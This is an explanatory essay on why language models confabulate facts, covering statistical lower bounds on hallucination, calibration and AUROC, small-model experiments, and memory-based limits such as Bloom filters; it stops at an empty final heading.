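# Which Kinds of Knowledge a Language Model Cannot Tell Apart from Its Own Confabulation

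## What would it take for a model to notice that it is making something up?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text and answers questions by producing a likely continuation, piece by piece. Sometimes the continuation is a plausible falsehood stated as fact. Most researchers call this a hallucination and others call it a confabulation; the two words mean the same thing here. The question here concerns models that answer from memory, without a search engine.

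For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt, which they ran in May 2025, told the model to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports similar errors from newer systems. When asked in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, three chatbots gave unrelated made-up answers, one of them an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange.

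An instruction to answer "if you know" requires a check that some machines can do easily. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a table of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. When a question is missing from the table, the program can tell because the lookup returns an empty result. A language model has no such table. It runs questions about Einstein and questions about a stranger through the same network, which always produces probabilities for the next piece of text and never returns an empty result.

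So to catch itself, a model's computation would have to run differently, in some detectable way, when the fact is missing. That difference would also have to affect the output, producing an "I don't know" or at least a hedge. The three wrong birthdays show that at least one of these conditions failed, but not which one.

### Why a fluent answer comes out anyway

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the web, books and other sources. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's internal settings to make the actual next token a little more probable. This produces a base model. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, for instance by rewarding helpful answers and discouraging false ones.

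Nothing in pretraining marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's post for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), explains that the model is given only examples of fluent language. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) adds that writers in the training text seldom give up halfway with "actually never mind, I have no idea".

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. When someone is typing that sentence on a phone, "sandwich" is an excellent suggestion after "tuna". But if a model writes the whole sentence unaided, it is almost certainly false, because there are far more possible lunches than lunches people actually ate. The model is predicting likely words in both cases. Kalai and Vempala turned this observation into a proof that, under certain conditions,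 base models must produce some falsehoods like this.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small eight-layer network on biographies of made-up people, each with a birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and home city. The network first learned what answers to each type of question look like in general, such as which cities appear as birthplaces and how often. Then it stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It began to connect particular names with particular cities only after that period.

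The researchers also tested the network on people who appeared nowhere in its training data. As soon as it began to learn facts about the people in the data, it began to give confident wrong answers about the others. Its confidence was lower overall for people outside the data, though, so it still partly distinguished the two groups. The network was tiny by commercial standards, with 44 million parameters outside its word embeddings, and it was trained only on biographies. Still, it seems significant that the network learned the form of an answer early and easily, and only later learned to link answers to particular people.

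*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) suggests why a model can give the right type of answer even when it has no link between the subject and the correct answer. In its experiments, some components of a model respond mainly to the subject of a question and others mainly to the relation it asks about, such as "plays the sport of". Each group raises the probability of wrong answers as well as right ones, but the correct answer becomes the most probable because both groups contribute to it. If the name is unfamiliar and the subject's contribution is weak or misleading, the relation's contribution should remain, so the model should still name a sport.

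Post-training could teach a model to stop at this point, and to some extent it does. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer only 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Yet a leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks the older model higher. If a model guesses "September 10" for somebody's birthday, it has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so developers who tune their models to such leaderboards reward guessing.

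### Five kinds of question

Whether an answer deserves trust depends a good deal on what could have produced it. Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, which don't. The distinction is more useful if it also allows for facts that a pattern makes likely but not certain, and for how often an arbitrary fact appears in the training data.

| Kind of question | Example | What could supply the answer |
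|---|---|---|
| Derivable | Is 572 less than 120,523? | A rule that the model can learn from other cases |
| Guessable | What is the nationality of a woman named Giulia Ferrari? | A pattern that favours one answer without settling it |
| Arbitrary, often repeated | When is Einstein's birthday? | Memory of many mentions |
| Arbitrary, seen once | When is the birthday of a person whose date appears in a single obituary? | Memory of one mention |
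| Arbitrary, never seen | When is the birthday of a person whose date appears in no training text? | Nothing |

The birthday questions differ only in the name, so neither the wording nor the type of answer shows which row a question belongs to. That depends on what the training data contained, which outsiders usually cannot check. Kalai's birthday may or may not have appeared in DeepSeek-V3's training data, but in either case the model could not produce the date.

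OpenAI illustrates the arbitrary rows with pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to label new photographs from millions already labeled "cat" or "dog", but if the labels are the pets' birthdays, no algorithm, however advanced, will reliably predict a new pet's birthday.

Models also get derivable questions wrong, for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. Reasoning helps here because the answer follows from the spelling, whereas a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name.

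Confabulation is harder for a model to notice when the answer is easy to guess. "Italian" is a sensible answer to a question about Giulia Ferrari's nationality, and quite possibly a correct one, but a model would also give it if its training data had never mentioned her.

### Three abilities that people often confuse

"Knowing what it knows" involves at least three abilities, though discussions of language models tend to treat them as one. A model might have any of them without the others.

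The most familiar distinction is between a fact the model has stored and one it has never encountered. Einstein's birthday and a stranger's make the cleanest comparison, because only the state of the model's memory differs. The words "if you know" in Kalai's prompt required the model to make this distinction.

A recalled answer differs from an inferred one in where it came from. Suppose the model outputs "Italian" as Giulia Ferrari's nationality. It may have recalled this from a biography in its training text, or inferred it from her name alone. Both routes can produce the same correct word, so grading the answer won't reveal which one the model took. The difference matters because the inference will fail for a Giulia Ferrari who was born in Buenos Aires and holds an Argentine passport.

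The model would also need to tell whether the answer to a question can be inferred, which is a judgment about the question itself, before any answer exists. The rule for comparing numbers is enough to compare 572 with 120,523, even if that comparison never appeared in the training text, but there is no similar rule for working out a person's birthday.

A model that could only detect whether it had met a fact would decline sums that it was able to do. If it could only detect whether an answer follows from a rule, it couldn't tell Einstein's birthday from the stranger's, so it would either withhold the first or make up the second. Catching an invented birthday takes both abilities, because the model has to detect that the date isn't in memory and that it can't get the date any other way. For Giulia Ferrari, the useful response is an answer marked as a guess, which would require some record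 of how the model reached it.

### Looking inside, and keeping score

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to ten fairly small open models. Before the models were trained to predict their accuracy, the correlation between their stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

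Researchers can look at the computation instead. For each position in the text, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which later layers use. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers, such as whether the answer will be right. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe as a baseline for their own method. They had a model answer 400 questions from each of several question sets, graded the answers, and trained the probe to predict correctness from the final hidden state. It did well on new questions of the same kind and worse on questions from another set.

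A successful probe is evidence that the hidden state contains the information, at least for that sort of question. A probe can't show whether the model uses that information.

A confidence score, whatever its source, can be good in two ways. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination means that the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones. Kalai and Vempala also use an older example, a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning.

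The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model that always reports 60% has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

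A second model also gets 60 answers out of 100 right. It reports 90% confidence on 60 of the questions and is right on 54 of them; it reports 15% on the other 40 and is right on 6. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is about 0.88. If it declined whenever its confidence was low, it would keep 54 of its 60 right answers and make 6 errors instead of 40. The model that always reports 60% can only answer every question or decline them all.

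Real systems fall between the two. Farquhar and colleagues proposed a method that has a model answer the same question ten times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how widely they vary. Three different birthdays in three attempts would be a strong warning. Across 30 combinations of model and task, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the simple probe. It cannot detect a wrong answer that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues reserve the word "confabulation" for wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details, a narrower sense than the one used here.

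Yona and colleagues put typical AUROC values for realistic factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate can reduce its errors to 5% by declining doubtful questions, but it then withholds 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share of correct answers withheld is still about 28%, and it drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. They argue that factual accuracy has improved mostly because models store more facts, and much less because models have become better at recognizing what they don't know. Storing more facts has its limits too. Around September 2026, *All evaluations* from Artificial Analysis listed 67% as the highest accuracy on the company's factual test, AA-Omniscience.

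OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison is harder to reconcile with that argument. The newer model's accuracy was two points lower than the older model's, but its error rate was 49 points lower, which would be hard to achieve if it had no way to detect the limits of its knowledge. Other differences between the two models could explain part of the result.

Any AUROC also depends heavily on the choice of questions. A crude sense of familiarity should be enough to sort most questions correctly if a test mixes Einstein's birthday with the birthdays of strangers, but it is much less informative if the training text mentioned everyone in the test only once or twice. The 0.79 from Farquhar and colleagues is an average over trivia, biomedical questions and arithmetic word problems, among others, so we can't tell from it which kinds of missing knowledge a model detects.

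## Why must a model guess about facts that no pattern determines?

We can use a model's training text to estimate how often a birthday missing from that text will come up, even though nobody can list the missing birthdays. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. To estimate the chance that the next item will be one that is not in a sample, we divide the number of items that appear exactly once in the sample by the sample's size.

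Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times. It mentions Einstein's 800 times and those of 200 strangers once each. Since 200 of the 1,000 mentions are of people who appear only once, we can estimate that about one in five further mentions should concern somebody new.

To see why this works, suppose the 1,000 mentions arrived in random order. The last mention named a new person only if that person appears nowhere among the other 999, which is true of the 200 people mentioned only once but not of Einstein. Each mention was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one named a new person is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The chance is nearly the same for mention number 1,001.

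The method works for any mix of common and rare items if the draws are independent, and it becomes very accurate in large samples. An estimate from a billion examples has a 99% chance of falling within about 0.02 percentage points of the true value, according to the error bound Kalai and colleagues use in the supplement to their 2026 paper.

Web text is not a set of independent draws, since people copy text from one page to another and developers remove duplicates. Kalai and Vempala think many facts appear only once even in a collection covering much of the web. That is fair to doubt, but public meeting notes and ordinary posts contain many unremarkable details that nobody repeats, and in many kinds of data the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the dataset grows.

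### From missing facts to false statements

A model with a gap in its training data could avoid stating a falsehood by writing about something else. Kalai and Vempala's proof explains why a model that predicts text well will not do this.

The argument assumes an idealised world in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that the training data make no unseen statement more likely to be true than any other. False statements also vastly outnumber true ones, just as the lunches people could have eaten outnumber the lunches they ate.

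Suppose that 20% of the facts in new text are missing from the training data. A model that matches the text must give about 20% of its probability to statements that are not in that data. Nothing in the data separates the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. About 20% of the model's output is then false, even though the training data contained no errors.

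"Matches the text" means that the model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. For every probability, all the statements that the model writes with that probability must together make up the same share of its output as of real text. This differs from the kind of calibration that compares stated confidence with the share of answers that are right. A model can be badly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense because it writes too few statements of some kind, whatever confidence it reports.

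With a probability of at least 99%, their bound is:

false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The monofact rate, the Good–Turing estimate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training documents, n. The last two terms are tiny when there are many documents and far more falsehoods than facts.

The bound depends heavily on calibration. A model that only repeats sentences from its training data never writes a falsehood, which is consistent with the bound because the model is badly calibrated. It assigns no probability to the 20% of facts that are new, so its miscalibration is at least 20%, which cancels the first term. Such a model also predicts new text poorly, and pretraining trains models to predict text.

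Kalai and Vempala also showed that no proof from the same assumptions could put the floor much higher. They described a model that memorises every fact in its training data and chooses at random among unseen statements at the rate the Good–Turing estimate gives. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its share of false statements is no higher than the monofact rate.

The lower bound on errors depends on the type of fact. If half of all posts about somebody's lunch appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. The bound applies only to arbitrary facts, so it doesn't cover derivable facts or predictable lunches. Some people eat the same lunch in the same place every day, and a model could learn their habits and make fewer errors about them.

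### Why producing true statements is harder than recognising them

Kalai and Vempala's proof left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes both and derives the earlier bound as a special case of a more general result about errors.

They compared writing with a simpler task, in which a classifier sees one statement at a time and labels it valid or erroneous. Half the test statements come from the training distribution and are all valid. The other half are drawn at random from the set of plausible errors.

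Any language model can do this job. Look up the probability that the model gives to a statement, and accept the statement if that probability is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that:

model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold as the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often such statements appear in real text.

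The factor of two comes from comparing the classifier's mistakes with the model's output. Each false statement the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of its test, but the model writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much.

The classifier can also reject true statements, because the model gives them too little probability. If statements below the threshold make up 30% of real text, a calibrated model must also put 30% of its own output below the threshold. True statements cannot make up all of that 30%, since there are only |V| of them and each gets a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false. In the classifier's test, the rejected true statements count for only 15%, because valid statements are half of the test, so the model's error rate is again about double the classifier's.

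No classifier can do better than a coin flip on birthdays missing from the training data, so its error rate on them is 50%. Doubling that rate gives an error rate close to 100% for the model when it answers.

Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining. If a model put too much or too little total probability above the threshold, multiplying all of those probabilities by some factor would improve its predictions. Training keeps making adjustments that improve predictions, so it should remove the mismatch if the network can represent such a change. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This supports the argument, but choosing among four options is much easier than writing a biography.

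Their proof does not depend on the model's architecture or on its writing one word at a time, so the same bound would apply to a different kind of network trained to match the same text.

### A floor for birthdays

The result for arbitrary facts, Theorem 2 in the 2025 paper, adds some structure. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers and independently of every other question. The training text either gives that answer or contains an "I don't know". A question is a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%:

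error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. A birthday in a fixed format has 364 wrong answers. Take a singleton rate of 20%, a billion training examples and a perfectly calibrated model:

| Term | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.00 |
| Minus 2/364 | −0.55 |
| Minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, with N = 1,000,000,000 | −0.50 |
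| Minus miscalibration | 0 |
| Lowest possible error rate | 18.95 |

So the model must give wrong birthdays at least about 19% of the time. This floor depends heavily on the size of the dataset. With a million examples, the same calculation gives a floor of only about 8%, and with 10,000 it gives a negative number, which doesn't rule out any error rate. A miscalibration of 19 points would also lower the floor in the table to roughly zero.

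Kalai and colleagues' proof relies on the fact that training data contain no information about the birthday of a person who never appears in them. We can therefore treat that birthday as if it were drawn at random after training. By then the model's probabilities and the classifier built from them are fixed, so neither can depend on the date.

The percentages are of mentions, not people. In the earlier example, 200 of the 201 people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 20% because Einstein accounts for most of the mentions. The error rate likewise assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. The 19% would not apply to a quiz that asked about each person equally often, because Einstein would have much less weight.

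The errors in the theorem concern people whom the training data never mention, and the number of singletons only serves to estimate how often such people will come up. Singletons themselves do appear in the data, and a model may memorise them. Some of the writing about the theorem makes it easy to misread as a prediction that models get singletons wrong. For example, the abstract of the 2026 version by Kalai and colleagues describes one-off details as facts that "yield unavoidable errors".

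The second half of the theorem describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate in the birthday example is at most about 20%, barely above the floor. The algorithm memorises every answer in its training data, including those that appear only once, so it gives all 200 strangers' birthdays correctly. All of its errors are about people absent from that data. Whether a real network can also retain a fact that appeared only once in training depends on its memory limits, which the theorem ignores.

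### Errors that need another explanation

When the singleton rate is zero, the formula gives no floor. Country capitals are an example, since all of them appear repeatedly in training text. Kalai and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that models rarely get them wrong. Sums are outside the theorem because they can be derived, so a model has no statistical reason to fail on a new one.

References to books and articles are harder for the theory to explain. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so even an article that nobody cites tends to appear on a personal web page, in a CV and in several indexes. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet models have become notorious for inventing references. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. Each chatbot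 gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. ChatGPT dated the dissertation to 2002, DeepSeek to 2005 at Harvard, and Llama to 2007 at MIT.

These answers do not contradict the theorem, because a lower bound allows for errors above it, but they do show that the theorem explains only part of the problem. Both papers identify the network itself as a likely cause. Kalai and Vempala mention its limited capacity, since it has to store much besides titles, and the 2026 paper adds that a network is less reliable than a database filled from the same training data.

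The miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK are a clearer case of a poor model. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly as DeepSeek-V3, with answers as high as 6 and 7. The reasoning model R1 counted correctly, and Kalai and colleagues assume that it had similar training data to V3. If so, V3 lacked a way of working with individual letters, and more examples would have been an inefficient remedy. Kalai and colleagues allow that such unusual questions might also be too rare in training, but R1's success makes that less likely.

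We can prove the same point for a trigram model, an older type of model that predicts each word from the two words before it. In both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the last two words are "out of". The model has no access to "she" or "he", so it cannot favour "her mind" in one sentence and "his mind" in the other. If the two sentences are equally common and these are the only possible endings, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much training data it has.

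Other facts follow from a rule, but no practical computation can recover them, so they are as unpredictable to a model as a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a securely encrypted message. The key and the message together determine the correct answer to "What is the decryption of this text?", but without the key, nobody can feasibly tell the right decryption from a random one. If a calibrated model cannot break the cipher and always gives an answer, it will get almost every such question wrong.

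### What happens in trained models

The proofs describe idealised data, and outsiders do not know the singleton rate of a commercial model's training text. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, therefore trained small models on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared.

The researchers began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training example was a line from the film database IMDb that listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some lines many times and others rarely, drew 10,000 examples, trained a model on them and had it write 10,000 lines. A generated line counted as a hallucination if it was not in the set of true lines, for example if it listed a real actor in a real film but named the wrong director.

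As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have had to hallucinate much more, but miscalibration also rose with the monofact rate, which lowers the minimum hallucination rate the theory predicts. The direction of the effect fits the theory well, but the slope is less informative because Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the type and size of model and with the data.

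They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by choosing some training lines and counting each pair of neighbouring items in them one extra time. This did not change the monofact rate, but it made the models too confident about the chosen lines. With 312 extra lines, about 6% of the training data in that test, the hallucination rate fell by half in some cases. When they repeated every line, the effect disappeared, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

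In the second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned neural networks on invented biographies. They used two sizes of T5 and two sizes of GPT-2, all small and old by current standards. Each biography had a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The share of biographies that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8% across training sets, and the networks learned faster and hallucinated less when that share was lower.

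For one set with a monofact rate of about 28%, the researchers trained the smaller T5 normally for two-thirds of the run, then showed it 5% of the examples ten times as often. The hallucination rate dropped by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high, as one would expect from the theory.

The results are less encouraging for GPT-2, whose architecture is closer to that of today's chatbots. Extra repetition late in training made it hallucinate more often, while repetition at the start reduced hallucinations by only 8% to 10%. Repetition at both stages did not help any of the models. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two architectures learn from repeated examples differently, but did not test this.

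Miao and Kearns's hallucination rate covers only text that the model wrote freely, so it doesn't show whether the method would help somebody who asks a question. A model can improve on this measure by writing more often about the people it knows well, and Miao and Kearns think that something like this happened. They scored prompted questions, such as a named person's birthday, separately. In the T5 run, accuracy on those questions stayed about the same after the extra repetition, while without the repetition it continued to improve slowly. So the method changed which facts the model wrote about, but there is little sign that the model became better at noticing when it didn't know the answer to a question.

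Kalai and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that this follow-up work "largely corroborates" the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination. That seems right for small models and controlled data. Nobody has measured all three quantities in a frontier model, and doing so would be hard because the same fact can appear in many wordings.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

In the post that OpenAI published for general readers, Kalai and colleagues list the inevitability of hallucinations among common misconceptions, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Their 2025 paper also has a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Still, readers often take these bounds as proof that language models will always hallucinate. Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* tells students that hallucinations are now known to be inevitable,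 and lists the 2025 paper among its sources.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that any language model used as a general problem solver must get some answers wrong. They define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a computable function that gives the correct output, and use results from learning theory to show that no language model can learn every computable function. They argue that this also applies to the real world, since their formal world is only a part of it.

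Proofs of this sort often use a diagonal argument. The proof numbers all possible models and the questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) identifies the same kind of argument behind a related proof that uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

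The diagonal argument does not show how often a model will be wrong on questions that people ask. The errors it guarantees could be so rare that no user would meet one, as that paper's title claims. The singleton bound is more useful in practice because it gives an error rate for a recognisable type of question.

The disagreement with Kalai and colleagues is also partly about definitions. Their counterexample is the program with a lookup table and a calculator. Read literally, Xu and colleagues' definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the question has an answer. No machine can answer every question correctly, but a machine can avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer some questions. If a hallucination is a plausible false answer, as the word usually means, Kalai and colleagues are right that it is avoidable in principle. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with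 the Open World Assumption* (2025) cites their paper but still uses "inevitable" in its title.

The lookup program is a weak reply on its own because it can answer very little. The algorithm in the second half of Theorem 2 is a better guide to what the theory implies. It has a complete record of the questions its training data answered, so it can distinguish people whose birthdays appeared in that data from people whose birthdays did not. It still gives wrong birthdays about 20% of the time because it imitates the training text. When the text would normally give a date, the algorithm gives one too, picking it at random if it has none stored. It could eliminate its errors by declining every question missing from its record, but it would then lose its calibration.

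The theorem therefore shows that imitating text produces false answers even in a system that can perfectly detect gaps in its own knowledge. It does not show that a model cannot detect those gaps. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve this, because a calibrated model would learn how often writers decline a given question. Writers decline when they lack the answer themselves, which has little to do with what the model has stored. Post-training can teach the model to decline instead of imitating the text, though the tests developers use often reward guessing.

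A neural network has no explicit record of the questions in its training data, so it would need some other signal to decide when to decline to answer, and that signal must not make it decline every new arithmetic problem too. Kalai and Vempala thought it conceivable that language models, perhaps even those of 2024, could distinguish a made-up book title from a correct inequality that nobody has written down, but their proof does not settle whether models can.

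## Why does limited memory make a model accept facts it never saw?

The ideal algorithm of Theorem 2 had enough memory to record every birthday in a training text. A language model's memory is limited because it has a fixed number of parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) worked out how much memory a model needs to tell the facts it saw in training from everything else, and what the best possible model does when it has less.

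Guo and Li limited the model's memory but made the rest of the task easy. The model sees every fact during training, along with some false statements labelled as false. In the test, any statement outside the set of facts counts as false, even a stranger's real birthday. The model never has to guess a missing fact, so the singleton rate doesn't affect the result. Even so, Guo and Li proved that the best model with limited memory accepts some statements it never saw as confidently as it accepts the facts.

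### Remembering a set without storing it

Computer scientists call this task membership testing, which means deciding whether a given item belongs to a stored set. The obvious method is to keep a complete list. In 1970 Burton Bloom proposed the Bloom filter, which uses less memory.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a name, a program runs it through several hash functions. Each one turns the name into a position in the row that looks random but is always the same for that name. The program sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a name later, it looks at the same positions. If any bit is 0, the program never added the name. If all of them are 1, the filter accepts the name, even though the bits may have been set for other names. So the filter accepts every name the program added, but it sometimes also accepts a name that was never added.

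Bloom's example was a hyphenation program. Simple rules covered 90% of a 500,000-word dictionary, and the program had to look up the other 10% on a slow disk. A filter holding the exceptions would prevent most of the unnecessary lookups, and a false alarm would waste only a little time. A language model answering from memory has no disk to check, so a false alarm can go straight into the answer.

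A Bloom filter that uses 9.6 bits per stored name wrongly accepts 1% of other names, however long the names are. *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (Dietzfelbinger and Pagh, 2008) explains that any method needs at least log2(1/ε) bits per stored name, where ε is the share of other names it wrongly accepts. For 1%, the minimum is 6.6 bits.

To see where the minimum comes from, suppose a list contains 1,000 names out of a billion possible ones. Picking one name out of a billion takes about 29.9 bits. A filter that accepts 1% of other names narrows the choice to about 10 million, and picking one out of 10 million takes only 23.3 bits. The filter must therefore store the remaining 6.6 bits for each name. Halving the false alarms requires one more bit per name.

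### The memory needed per fact

A Bloom filter returns yes or no, whereas a model can give a score between 0 and 1. Guo and Li's theorem covers both. Let P be the distribution of scores that the model gives to facts, and Q the distribution of scores it gives to falsehoods. If falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, the memory needed per fact is the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between P and Q that keeps errors within the chosen limits:

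KL(P‖Q) = sum over all scores s of P(s) × log2(P(s) ÷ Q(s))

For each score, the formula divides the share of facts that get it by the share of falsehoods that do, then averages the logarithm of this ratio over the facts. If the two shares are equal for every score, the divergence is zero. The model then needs no memory, but its scores can't separate facts from falsehoods. If the model accepts every fact and 1% of falsehoods, the ratio for "yes" is 100, and log2(100) gives the same 6.6 bits as before.

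A model can also save memory by rejecting some of the facts. For yes-or-no decisions, the theorem gives these minimum costs in bits per fact:

| Share of facts accepted | 10% of falsehoods accepted | 1% accepted | 0.1% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

As the number of possible falsehoods grows without limit, a model that accepts none of them must either have unlimited memory or reject every fact.

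### Why no threshold removes the errors

Guo and Li then asked which scores a model should give to minimize log-loss, a standard penalty in machine learning. Log-loss is −ln(x) for a fact with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a falsehood with score x. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so one might expect a model that is short of memory to give doubtful statements middling scores.

The best arrangement turns out to be quite different. Every fact gets the same high score, x*. A fraction q of the falsehoods gets exactly that score too, and all the other falsehoods get 0. The two values follow from the average penalties:

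x* = e^(−average penalty on facts)

q = average penalty on falsehoods ÷ −ln(1 − x*)

If the average penalty is 0.105 on facts and 0.023 on falsehoods, the model gives facts a confidence x* of 0.90 and gives the same confidence to a fraction q = 1% of falsehoods. It needs log2(1/q) bits of memory per fact, which is again 6.6.

A model gains nothing by giving a falsehood a middling score that no fact shares. That score already identifies the falsehood, so the model could lower it to 0 and avoid the penalty without storing anything more. The model saves memory only when it gives falsehoods the same score as facts, because it then doesn't have to distinguish them.

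Suppose a developer lets this model answer only when its score is at least 0.90. Every fact passes, and so does 1% of the falsehoods. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.91, nothing passes. No later step that uses only the score can separate the facts from those falsehoods, because their scores are identical.

Guo and Li call this the optimal way to fail, but that depends on the choice of log-loss. With 2.3 bits of memory per fact, a model could accept half of the facts and only 1% of falsehoods, as the table shows, and someone worried about invented facts might well prefer that. The log-loss optimum for the same memory accepts all the facts and 20% of falsehoods. No threshold on its scores can produce the more cautious result, so a developer who wanted that result would have to train the model for a different goal.

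### Storing a birthday and recognising its owner

A language model has to produce answers as well as judge them, and the two jobs need separate memory. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh describe a data structure that records whether each name on a list is a girl's or a boy's. It needs barely more than one bit per name because it doesn't store the names themselves. When someone looks up a name that was never on the list, this very simple system still returns "girl" or "boy" with no sign that the answer is meaningless, which closely resembles confabulation.

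Storing a person's birthday takes log2(365), or about 8.5 bits. A data structure with only 8.5 bits per person returns the right date for everyone whose birthday it stores and an arbitrary date for everyone else. To return a date for no more than 1% of people whose birthdays it doesn't store, it needs another 6.6 bits per stored person, or about 15.2 in all. *Adjacency Sketches in Adversarial Environments* (2023) proves that no structure can return the right dates and keep false matches this low with appreciably less memory, provided there are enough possible names.

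Guo and Li's theorem leads to the same total. If we test a stranger's name with each of the 365 dates, the model can accept only about one false statement in 36,500 to keep the chance of accepting any of them to 1%, and log2(36,500) is 15.2.

Storing the dates and recognising whose they are takes 78% more memory than storing the dates alone. With 8.5 million bits, a system could store a million birthdays but be unable to tell strangers from people on the list, or it could store about 560,000 and mistake only 1% of strangers for people on the list. The system with a million birthdays would score higher on a test that covers only people on the list.

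With less than 8.5 bits per person, even the stored dates become unreliable. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) derives the lowest possible error rate on facts a model has seen. For questions with ten equally likely answers, perfect recall takes 3.3 bits per fact. By the paper's formula, a model that has half that memory and must answer every question gets at least 26% of the answers wrong. In experiments with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, errors on facts from training rose as the researchers added facts without enlarging the trainable part of the network.

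### Testing the prediction on trained networks

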